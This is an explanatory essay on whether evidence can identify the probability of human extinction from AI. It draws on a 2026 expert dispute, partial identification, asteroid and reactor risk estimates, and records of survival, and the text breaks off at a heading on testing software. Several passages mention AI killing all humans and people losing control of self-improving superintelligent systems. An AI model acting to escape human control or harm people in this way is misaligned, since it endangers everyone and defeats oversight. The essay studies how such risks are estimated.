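# Can the Probability of Human Extinction Be Identified from Evidence?

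## What it means to identify, estimate and calibrate an extinction probability

An extinction probability is the probability that no humans remain alive by a stated date, either from all causes together or from a named one such as artificial intelligence (AI). People inside and outside the AI industry have offered such figures for AI for years, mostly under the informal name p(doom), ranging from zero to 99.99 per cent. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, drawing on a 2023 New York Times article, traces the name to a Boston programmer in 2009. Such a wide range raises the question of whether any evidence people could collect would determine a single value. Statisticians and econometricians split that question into identification (whether unlimited data of the available kind could fix the value), estimation (how close a finite amount of data comes to it) and calibration (whether a forecaster's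 stated probabilities match how often things happen).

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His thread, as reproduced in NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, contains no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems act as people intend), agreed with Coxon that "AI could kill all humans" and added a percentage. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." NDTV reported that he considers the risk from present models low. He is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, that arises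 when AI systems improve themselves. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* pointed out that Anthropic has not adopted his figure.

A day after Coxon's resignation, the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he believed there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade (NDTV Profit, *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable*, 2026). Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent. But he also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

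Retellings began to change or drop details almost at once. L'Express attributed the 10 per cent to Coxon. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his "next decade" as "by 2030". Retellings also tended to drop the "more than" sign, although ">10%" is a lower limit that someone who privately thinks 60 per cent could also endorse. The original wording is itself imprecise, since the probability that AI *could* kill everyone differs from the probability that it *will*. Hubinger presumably meant the latter, and everyone seems to have read him that way.

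### Event, cause, date and course of action

Hubinger's sentence is still more complete than most, because it contains an event, a cause and a deadline. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Unlike extinction, both of these outcomes leave survivors. After a collapse, they may rebuild. Under permanent disempowerment, they never regain control over their future, though they may live comfortably and for a very long time.

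If "catastrophe" covers all three outcomes, its probability can't be lower than that of extinction alone, and it may be much higher. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. Shendruk lists the same range in a table of p(doom) values, after defining p(doom) as the probability of human extinction. If Scribner's description is right, Amodei's extinction probability is no higher than his figure for catastrophe, and could be 20 per cent or 1 per cent. Hinton's figures also refer to different outcomes. He gave the BBC 10 per cent for the death of all humans within a decade, whereas the 10 to 20 per cent in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* is for "catastrophic harm", with no date.

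An extinction forecast also has to define the cause it covers. Scribner describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, one forecaster might attribute the extinction to AI and another to bioterrorism. That choice can change an estimate considerably, as can the choice between forecasting one cause and forecasting all of them. Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column of 23 September 2026, cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. The systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5 per cent.

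A 10 per cent risk is a larger claim when it covers a shorter period. To illustrate, if the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would come to about 1 per cent a year, and a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. But 10 per cent by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22 per cent over the decade, so Shendruk's slip roughly doubles the claim. If Hubinger is right about where the risk comes from, it is unlikely to be constant. Coxon agrees. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that there is no extinction risk right now because current models are not intelligent enough. On their account, nearly all the risk comes from systems that nobody has built yet, so a figure for any given year depends heavily on when those systems arrive.

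Speakers most often leave out the course of action. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Imagine someone who gives extinction 18 per cent if the companies keep racing and 2 per cent if governments enforce such a ban, and who thinks the two equally likely. Her overall figure is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 2 = 10 per cent. A second person, certain that no ban will come, gives 10 per cent for the race itself. They state the same number and disagree about almost everything a government would want to know. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, avoids this by asking experts about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 *under the current business path*. (The highest answer, for dangerous AI capabilities, was 21.5 per cent; the event is again much wider than extinction.)

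### Chance and credence

Even with all four parts in place, "10 per cent" can mean either a physical chance or a degree of belief. Suppose someone in a closed room repeatedly tosses a bent coin. The coin has some fixed tendency to land heads, which depends on the metal and the throw, not on anyone's opinion. This tendency is a physical chance, called the coin's *bias* here. An observer outside the room who knows nothing about the coin might give heads 50 per cent. That is her credence, her degree of belief expressed as a probability. She isn't making a mistake, but nobody can learn anything about the metal from her credence.

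A coin's chance of landing heads has an obvious meaning because the coin can be tossed repeatedly, but the next decade happens only once. One way to give meaning to the chance of extinction in that decade is to imagine running it many times from the same starting conditions and ask in what share of the runs everyone dies. Nobody can carry out those runs, and some people will doubt that such a share exists, but people can hold credences about extinction whether or not it does.

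Hinton's remarks to the BBC are consistent once credence is distinguished from chance. He has a credence of about 10 per cent, and he denies that anyone has a method for deriving the chance from evidence. He told NDTV Profit's sister channel that his 10 to 20 per cent was a gut feeling. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, replied that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". That is a fair objection to anyone who presents 10 per cent as a measured chance. It applies at least as strongly to Huang's own figure, a 0 per cent chance that AI destroys the world by 2030, for which he has no measurement either.

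Shendruk goes further and argues that p(doom) is a hunch expressed as a percentage, because nobody has measured or calculated anything and extinction has no baseline like a century of aviation records. She is right about how people arrive at these figures. But a baseline is only one kind of data, and its absence doesn't settle what other data, alone or combined with assumptions, could establish.

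### The hidden coin

Now suppose that the observer in the closed room learns about the tosses only through a device on the door. After each toss the device shows heads, shows tails or stays dark. Any result it shows is correct, but she doesn't know how the device works, including whether it goes dark more often after heads than after tails. Over a very long run it shows heads on 6 per cent of tosses and tails on 54 per cent, and stays dark on the other 40 per cent.

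What is the coin's bias? At one extreme every dark toss was tails, and the bias is 6 per cent. At the other every dark toss was heads, and it is 46 per cent. Every value in between fits equally well, given a suitable device:

| Coin's bias (chance of heads) | Share of heads the device shows | Share of tails the device shows | Record: heads / tails / dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 57.4% | 6 / 54 / 40 |
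| 10% | 60% | 60% | 6 / 54 / 40 |
| 40% | 15% | 90% | 6 / 54 / 40 |
| 46% | 13.0% | 100% | 6 / 54 / 40 |

More tosses don't narrow the 40-point gap between the lowest and highest possible bias. They reduce the typical sampling error of the observed 6 per cent from about 2.4 percentage points after 100 tosses to about 0.02 after a million, so she ends up knowing the last column almost perfectly.

The formal definition generalizes the table. Let θ be a full description of the mechanism, here the coin's bias and the device's two reporting rates, and let D(θ) be the distribution of observations that θ implies. Two descriptions θ and θ′ are *observationally equivalent* if D(θ) = D(θ′), in which case no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. A feature of the mechanism, such as the bias, is *identified* if it has the same value in all equivalent descriptions. If its value varies,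 the values it takes across those descriptions form the *identification region*, here 6 to 46 per cent. The feature is *partially identified* when this region is wider than a point but narrower than the full range of possible values.

The idea comes from econometrics. Tjalling Koopmans set out the problem in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), and the textbook case is supply and demand. Market records contain the prices and quantities at which the two curves met, but many different pairs of curves would have met at the same points. Economists of that period mostly looked for assumptions strong enough to single out one answer. From the late 1980s, Charles Manski and others developed the alternative of reporting the whole region of possible answers. Maringgele (2025) summarizes this history in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a thesis at the Technical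 University of Munich. Manski's central point is that each added assumption narrows the answer but makes it less credible.

In the coin example, stronger assumptions give a narrower range for the bias. If the observer assumes that the device goes dark independently of the outcome, the bias is 6 / 60, exactly 10 per cent. If she assumes only that it shows heads at least as readily as tails, the range is 6 to 10 per cent. If she assumes only that the device is accurate whenever it lights up, the range is 6 to 46 per cent. Without even that assumption, the record does not restrict the bias at all, because a device that ignored the coin and showed heads, tails or nothing at random in the proportions 6, 54 and 40 would produce the same record with any coin. All of these assumptions fit the record, so she needs another kind of observation to choose between them, such as a few hundred tosses with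 the door open.

A wide region can still be useful. Maringgele gives the hypothetical case of a school programme whose average effect is about zero. An analysis by bounds might show that the programme helped between 12 and 23 per cent of pupils and harmed others enough to cancel the gain, although the average alone would suggest that it did nothing. The range is enough to argue against scrapping the programme, even without an exact figure for the share who benefited.

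Under the same structure, two observers with different hunches about the device will come to agree on the record as tosses accumulate, but their credences about the coin may never converge, because the record fits every value inside the region equally well. Expert disagreement that persists despite a great deal of shared evidence therefore does not prove that one side is unreasonable.

### Estimation and calibration

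Estimation is the step from a finite sample to a value or a range, and it can fail even where identification holds. If a window replaces the device, the coin's bias is identified, because enough tosses would reveal it to any precision. But an observer who watches only three tosses of a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time will see no heads about 73 per cent of the time, and if she takes the observed frequency as her estimate, she will conclude that heads never happens. If the device is put back, identification fails instead. After a million tosses, she can estimate everything shown on the door very precisely but still cannot determine the coin's bias.

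Calibration is a property of a forecaster's record. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives 20 per cent happen about 20 per cent of the time, and so on for every other figure she gives. Even if she knew the coin's bias from watching a million tosses through the window, she could announce 25 per cent before every throw, out of caution or to get attention (a common motive for forecasts, Harford observes), and be badly calibrated. She can also be well calibrated and wrong about the coin, which matters more for extinction. Suppose she says 10 per cent before every toss, and a judge scores her only on the tosses that the device shows. Heads make up 6 of every 60, so her record is perfect, but the coin in the room may still be the 40 per cent one. She can also be calibrated without a good estimate for any particular coin. If a drawer holds coins whose biases average 10 per cent, she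 can say 10 per cent for each of them, and heads will come up about one time in ten over the whole drawer, although she knows nothing about any single coin.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed dealing with vague experts by tying their forecasts to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is about the death of all humans. If the event happens, nobody is left to score the forecast. If it doesn't, that single outcome does little to show who was better calibrated, because forecasters at 10 per cent and 1 per cent both expected survival. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook tries to get round this with forecasts of smaller losses, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds upwards, some of which people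 will live to observe. A good record on those would be evidence about the forecasters, but it would carry over to extinction only if people who are good at forecasting the smaller losses are also good at forecasting extinction, which is an assumption.

Researchers can test present AI models, count incidents and note that humanity has survived so far. But the systems that worry Hubinger and Coxon don't exist yet, and nobody knows how the behavior of today's models relates to what those systems would do. More tests of present models will therefore improve the record, but may not narrow the range of possible values for the overall probability of extinction. An extinction estimate has many parts, however, and the evidence may constrain some of them. For each part, we need to determine whether the evidence identifies its value, only bounds it, or leaves every value from 0 to 1 open.

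## Unprecedented events whose probability can be estimated

Evidence can identify the probability of an event that has never happened. No asteroid a kilometre wide has struck Earth in recorded history, so Shendruk's complaint that extinction has no baseline like the aviation record also applies to impacts of that size. Yet astronomers' estimates of how often such impacts happen agree to within about 20 per cent, because astronomers can measure the parts of the calculation separately.

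### Asteroids

The long-run frequency of asteroid impacts above a given size is the number of asteroids above that size on orbits near Earth's, multiplied by the average chance that an individual asteroid hits Earth in a given year.

To get the number, astronomers have to correct for the asteroids their telescopes miss. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) use the Catalina Sky Survey, which detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects between 2013 and 2022. They simulate large numbers of asteroids with every kind of orbit and brightness, and calculate what share of each kind the survey would have detected. If it would detect a quarter of the asteroids of some kind and it detected 500, about 2,000 exist. Astronomers can make this correction because they know roughly when their telescopes would miss an asteroid, whereas the observer of the hidden coin didn't know when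 the device on the door went dark.

Telescopes record an asteroid's brightness, however, and the damage from an impact depends on its size. A dark asteroid that reflects 3 per cent of the light it receives is about 2.4 times as wide as an equally bright one that reflects 17 per cent, and has over 13 times the volume. Nesvorný and colleagues took the mix of dark and bright asteroids from 428 objects that an infrared space telescope had measured. They estimated that there are 830 near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, plus or minus 60, and found that this mix was the largest source of error they could characterize. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids of that size as already discovered, with about 50 left to find. The number already discovered is higher than the central estimate of 830 for the total, which indicates how imprecise these counts are.

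The laws of gravity that predict eclipses also predict the paths of asteroids, so researchers can estimate the chance of an impact by simulating a population of asteroids and counting the collisions with Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports a simulation of 5 million objects in which three hit Earth, or 4 chances in a billion per object per year. With an estimated 22,800 asteroids larger than 140 metres, that rate implies one impact about every 11,000 years. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate one every 20,000 years or so. The two results are consistent, because the sampling error on a count of three gives a range from about one impact every 4,000 years to one every 50,000. This uncertainty is a problem of estimation rather than identification, since a larger simulation would reduce it.

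Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that a near-Earth asteroid wider than a kilometre has, on average, a little under a 2 in 1,000 chance of hitting Earth per million years. Multiplying that by the 830 asteroids of this size gives about 1.6 impacts per million years, or one every 640,000 years.

Both factors assume that undiscovered asteroids have orbits much like those of known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* defends this assumption by arguing that a population on quite different orbits could have stayed hidden only if every survey since asteroid hunting began had the same bias.

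### Extrapolating from small impacts

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects numerical forecasts of AI extinction but accepts numerical estimates of asteroid risk. It attributes the success of the asteroid estimates to extrapolation from thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls with energy. The same relation then gives the frequency of large impacts that nobody has seen.

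Extrapolating from smaller impacts alone would have underestimated how often kilometre-wide asteroids hit Earth. In *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors*, Deam, Devillepoix and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,202 fireballs that a camera network recorded over ten years. They found that above about 2 kilograms, the number of objects heavier than a mass M falls roughly as M to the power of minus 1.06. An earlier study of larger fireballs found an exponent of minus 0.90. One estimate from fireball records is that an object wider than 10 metres reaches Earth about every ten years. A kilometre-wide asteroid has a million times the mass of a 10-metre one, so the first exponent would put impacts of that size 23 million years apart, and the second 2.5 million. Telescope observations put them 640,000 years apart, so the extrapolations underestimate the frequency by a factor of between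 4 and 36.

Even the starting point of the extrapolation is disputed. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) uses fireball data from US government satellites to estimate 0.467 impacts a year at around 10 metres, roughly ten times the rate implied by telescope surveys. Nesvorný and colleagues' model predicts only one such impact every 40 years, and they call its mismatch with the fireball record "a problem". Small asteroids may be darker than the model assumes, or planets' gravity may tear apart larger ones that pass nearby. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) considers comet-like objects as another possible explanation but treats the discrepancy as unresolved.

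The dispute matters for anyone worried about broken windows, but much less for extinction, because astronomers can count the large asteroids directly. The Moon offers a partly independent check. A kilometre-wide asteroid makes a lunar crater about 20 kilometres across, and Nesvorný and colleagues' predicted cratering rate falls between the two standard estimates from crater counts. (It is a loose check, since the large craters are mostly on old terrain and may record an earlier population of asteroids.)

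### From impact to extinction

The weakest step is the inference from an impact to human extinction. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 19 metres wide, and Deam and colleagues give its energy as 500 kilotonnes of TNT. At the same speed and density, a kilometre-wide asteroid would release about 73,000 megatonnes. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* puts the threshold for global effects at about a kilometre. Whether anyone would survive such an impact depends on how much dust and soot reaches the upper atmosphere, how long harvests fail and how people respond, and nobody has observed any of these at that scale.

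The estimated frequency of extinction-causing impacts depends heavily on how large an asteroid it would take to kill everyone. Nesvorný and colleagues estimate about 30 impacts per billion years by asteroids wider than 5 kilometres. If extinction requires an asteroid of that size, the frequency is one in 33 million years, about 50 times lower than if one kilometre is enough. If some people would survive even the larger impact, the frequency is lower still.

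The impact rate still limits how high the probability can be. If an asteroid narrower than a kilometre can't cause extinction, the long-run chance of extinction by asteroid is at most 1 in 640,000 a year, or about 0.0016 per cent per decade, whatever size is actually needed. The probability is therefore partially identified, as defined in the previous section, with an identification region from about zero to 0.0016 per cent per decade. Few decisions would depend on where in that region the true value lies.

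Surveys can lower the ceiling for the present decade further. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can predict its path instead of relying on an average impact rate. If the 874 large asteroids that NASA lists are all on safe paths for the next ten years, only the 50 or so not yet found could strike without warning, and the ceiling drops to less than one in a million for the decade. The remaining search is mostly for smaller asteroids. NASA estimates that about 14,000 asteroids wider than 140 metres, more than half the total, are still to be found. According to the Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, that telescope's ten-year survey, which began in June 2026, should raise the known share from about 40 to 70 per cent. An impact by one of these smaller asteroids could devastate a region, but it would not threaten humanity as a whole.

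### Reactors

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, no American light-water power reactor had suffered a core melt, so the study estimated the probability of one from the failure rates of parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of two techniques for making such estimates. An *event tree* starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of outside power, and follows it forward through the success or failure of each safety system. A *fault tree* works backward from an unwanted event, such as core damage, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. It connects these failures with AND gates, where every failure below the gate has to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough.

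Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years and then needs at least one of two emergency pumps to cool the core. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, so both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But both pumps also depend on the same emergency generator, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The OR gate combines these two ways of losing cooling, giving a failure probability of about 1.1 in 1,000 for each power loss. At 0.05 power losses a year, that is about one core-damage accident per 18,000 years of operation. An analyst who forgot the shared generator would have estimated one per 200,000 years.

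The Reactor Safety Study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for around 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts at that rate was 0.7. There had been three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the last destroyed three cores. If the estimate had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4 per cent.

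This counts against the prediction less than it seems to, because the study analyzed American plants and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with quite different weaknesses. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. The predicted rate gives about a 22 per cent chance of at least one melt in that time. The American record can't show whether the study was right or wrong, since a true rate several times higher would fit a single accident just as well. On the worldwide record, the estimate was too low by a factor of perhaps four if one counts accidents, or seven if one counts melted cores.

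The Fukushima accident illustrates where fault trees tend to go wrong. The tsunami flooded backup generators that were supposed to fail independently, like the forgotten generator in the example. Better data on individual generators would not have revealed this shared risk to an analyst who had not thought of a flood.

### Three conditions

Asteroid and reactor estimates work, to the extent that they do, because of three conditions. Experts agree on how the event would happen. They have data relevant to the mechanism's parameters, such as the brightness and orbits of asteroids or the failure rates of pumps. And they can test the extrapolation against smaller or more common events of the same kind.

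Agreement on the mechanism lets analysts decide which quantities to measure and how to combine them. Without it, they could not use a pump's failure rate to estimate the probability of an accident. Jackson and colleagues think that classical risk assessment fits AI poorly for this reason. Its users assume that they can list most failure modes in advance, but large language models work in open-ended settings, and their errors can be hard to notice. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that the unknowns in AI concern technological progress and governance, for which nobody has equations comparable to those of gravity. Experts also disagree about the mechanism by which AI could cause extinction.

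An estimate can meet these conditions to different degrees. Asteroid estimates meet all three for the probability of an impact, but they lose most of that support when extended to the probability of extinction. Reactor estimates meet the first two fairly well and can be checked against the accident record to within a factor of several, but it is less clear what counts as meeting the third.

### When the extrapolation carries the weight

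Someone might hope to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, or from war, by recording smaller disasters and extending the pattern. Many kinds of loss roughly follow a *power law*, in which the chance that an event exceeds a size x falls in proportion to x to the power of minus α. The exponent α describes how quickly large events become rare. Among events that exceed a threshold t, the share that also exceed 1,000t is then

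P(X > 1,000t | X > t) = 1,000^(−α).

A disaster that killed everyone alive would kill about 1,000 times as many people as one that killed 8 million. The table gives the share for three exponents. Its last column shows how sampling error affects the share if an analyst estimates α from 50 events. It uses the usual approximation that the standard error is α divided by the square root of the number of events.

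| Exponent α | Share of events that exceed a threshold 1,000 times larger | Range within two standard errors, from 50 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.2% to 8.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.014% to 0.71% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 0.00017% to 0.059% |

Changing α from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the estimate by a factor of a thousand. Even if the power law is exactly right, 50 events leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of 7 in the first row and about 350 in the last.

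Wars are a hard test because their death tolls vary widely. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) fits a power law to the battle deaths of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, which gives an α of about 0.53, with an error of 0.07. Taken literally, 2 to 4 per cent of wars above a large threshold are at least 1,000 times deadlier than that threshold. But the power law must fail above some size, because the Second World War killed about 17 million people in battle, and 1,000 times that is about twice the population of the world.

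Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb accounted for this ceiling in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), which covers about 2,000 years of conflict. They adjusted the distribution so that no war could kill more people than exist. They still estimated that the true average number of deaths per conflict was well above the average in the historical record. When α is below 1, a few enormous wars account for most of the expected deaths, and a record of ordinary length is likely to have missed the worst of them.

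Neither study can establish how the distribution of war sizes continues between the largest war on record and extinction. The same data fit both a power law that continues to extinction and one that stops at a billion deaths because the survivors are too scattered to fight. Data on more wars of the usual size would make the estimate of α more precise but wouldn't show which of the two is right. A model of a mechanism, such as how smoke from burning cities affects harvests, could help to settle the question, but the estimate would then depend on that model rather than on the fitted curve. When extrapolating from small impacts gave astronomers the wrong answer for large ones, they could count the large asteroids instead, but nobody can count wars that haven't happened yet.

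### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a calculation that meets all three conditions may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks the chance of a mistake can matter more than the risk that the calculation reports. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that people need is

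P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and its argument looks so solid that a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. She thinks catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to her estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. Her total is therefore about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

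A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

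The main example is the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk of a particular disaster at the RHIC collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsound, which is over a million times the risk it reported. The argument did have a flaw, which physicists noticed only after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was lower, below 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but it shows that errors can survive expert review. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a physicist speaking of collider risks below 10^−40, though it is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to support such a small number.

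Ord and colleagues argue that although unknown errors could make the true risk smaller, a reported risk close to zero leaves hardly any room below it, so almost any alternative value raises the total. They accept that their own paper may be wrong. Even if it has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, and the report's figure of one in a billion should be accepted in that case, the remaining 10 per cent brings the total to about one in 10 million.

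The main difficulty is estimating P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and the 1 in 1,000 in their example is only an illustration. Without a value for this term, the formula gives only a range for P(X). The lower bound is P(X | A)P(A), if a flawed argument never conceals a disaster, and the upper bound is P(X | A)P(A) + P(¬A), if it always does. In the example, the range runs from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Its width is the chance that the argument is flawed, just as the share of dark tosses set the width of the range for the hidden coin.

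A second argument that doesn't depend on the first narrows the range of probability estimates. Physicists first argued that any tiny black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They then argued that black holes unable to evaporate would probably also keep their electric charge, in which case those created by cosmic rays would already have done damage. They added that dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The danger could be real only if all three arguments failed. Telescope observations and lunar craters similarly provide independent evidence about the risk from asteroids.

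When an estimate of extinction risk is as high as those discussed for AI, allowing for errors in the argument can raise or lower it. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of a flaw barely changes a moderately high estimate, perhaps from 10 to 10.001 per cent. This holds only if the argument is very likely to be sound. If the argument for a 10 per cent extinction probability has an even chance of being unsound, and nobody can say how large the risk is in that case, the total probability could be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent.

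## What a record without catastrophe can show

Calculations that build a probability from parts go wrong when an analyst leaves out a part, as with the flooded generators at Fukushima. A record of survival avoids that problem because it covers every danger humanity has faced so far, whether or not anyone knew about it. But a short record rules out only very high risks, and even a long one helps only if the future resembles the past.

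### Zero events in n years

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would give the observed run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they can't reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95 per cent upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

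For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the record of widely used AI chatbots is about four years long. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. The table gives the limits for records of these lengths and for two longer ones.

| Years without the event | Upper limit per year | The same limit per decade |
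|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 99.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 31% |
| 284 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.015% |

Even if the risk from AI were constant, it would take 284 years of survival to reject a 10 per cent chance of extinction per decade, and Hubinger's figure is higher than 10 per cent. Four years of survival were about 96 per cent likely if the risk is 10 per cent a decade, and certain if the risk is zero, as Huang claims. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.04, meaning that survival was 1.04 times as probable under zero risk as under the 10 per cent risk. The record so far gives almost no reason to prefer Huang's figure to Hubinger's.

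A clean record sets no lower limit on the risk of extinction, since a risk of zero would guarantee such a record. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so researchers will always have a clean record, and that record alone can give them only an upper limit.

For AI, the assumption of constant risk is hard to defend. If the risk varies from year to year, the chance of a clean record over n years is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the risk in year i. The record therefore limits the average of the past risks, but future risks don't appear in the product. A risk that was zero through 2026 and will be 20 per cent in 2030 would produce the same record to date as a risk that stays at zero forever. Without an assumption that links future risk to past risk, survival so far is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for any later year.

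AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so the record of past models is weak evidence about the safety of future ones. Hubinger and Coxon expect the danger to come from future systems. They would also expect no catastrophe up to now, so the record can't count against their view.

### Natural extinction

Constant risk is a better assumption for asteroids and volcanoes, because new technology has not made them more frequent. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this assumption to put an upper bound on the total risk of extinction from natural causes. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the chance that a species lasts at least t years is e^(−μt). They compare each possible rate with a negligible one, 1 in 100 million a year, under which humanity was almost certain to survive to the present.

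Modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year would make 200,000 years of survival ten times less likely than the negligible rate does, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 would make it a million times less likely. Older starting points give lower limits:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Rate that makes survival 10 times less likely | Rate that makes it a million times less likely |
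|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row depends on a choice of reference class, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to count. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, but the record counts as free of extinction because one line survived. The first row is already informative, since a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.011 per cent per decade, nearly 900 times lower than the 10 per cent that Hinton thought not unreasonable for AI.

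Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their limits against extinction rates for other species. The highest fossil estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Species on the human branch of the family tree typically lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. There were also 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. All these rates are below the limits from the Ethiopian fossils.

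One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years, while another is once every 1.1 million years. If the higher frequency is right, there have been about a dozen during the human record, and people must be able to survive most such eruptions. That fits archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

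These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined since prehistory. Nobody in the Stone Age faced nuclear weapons or AI, so 200,000 years of survival can't show that either is safe. Some dangers are mixed, such as a natural disease that spreads by air travel, and the record still limits the natural part of their risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who claims natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also claim that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the limit is based on the two-million-year record. Nearly all of the claimed risk would then come from modern conditions, for which the long record has no data.

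### Testing software

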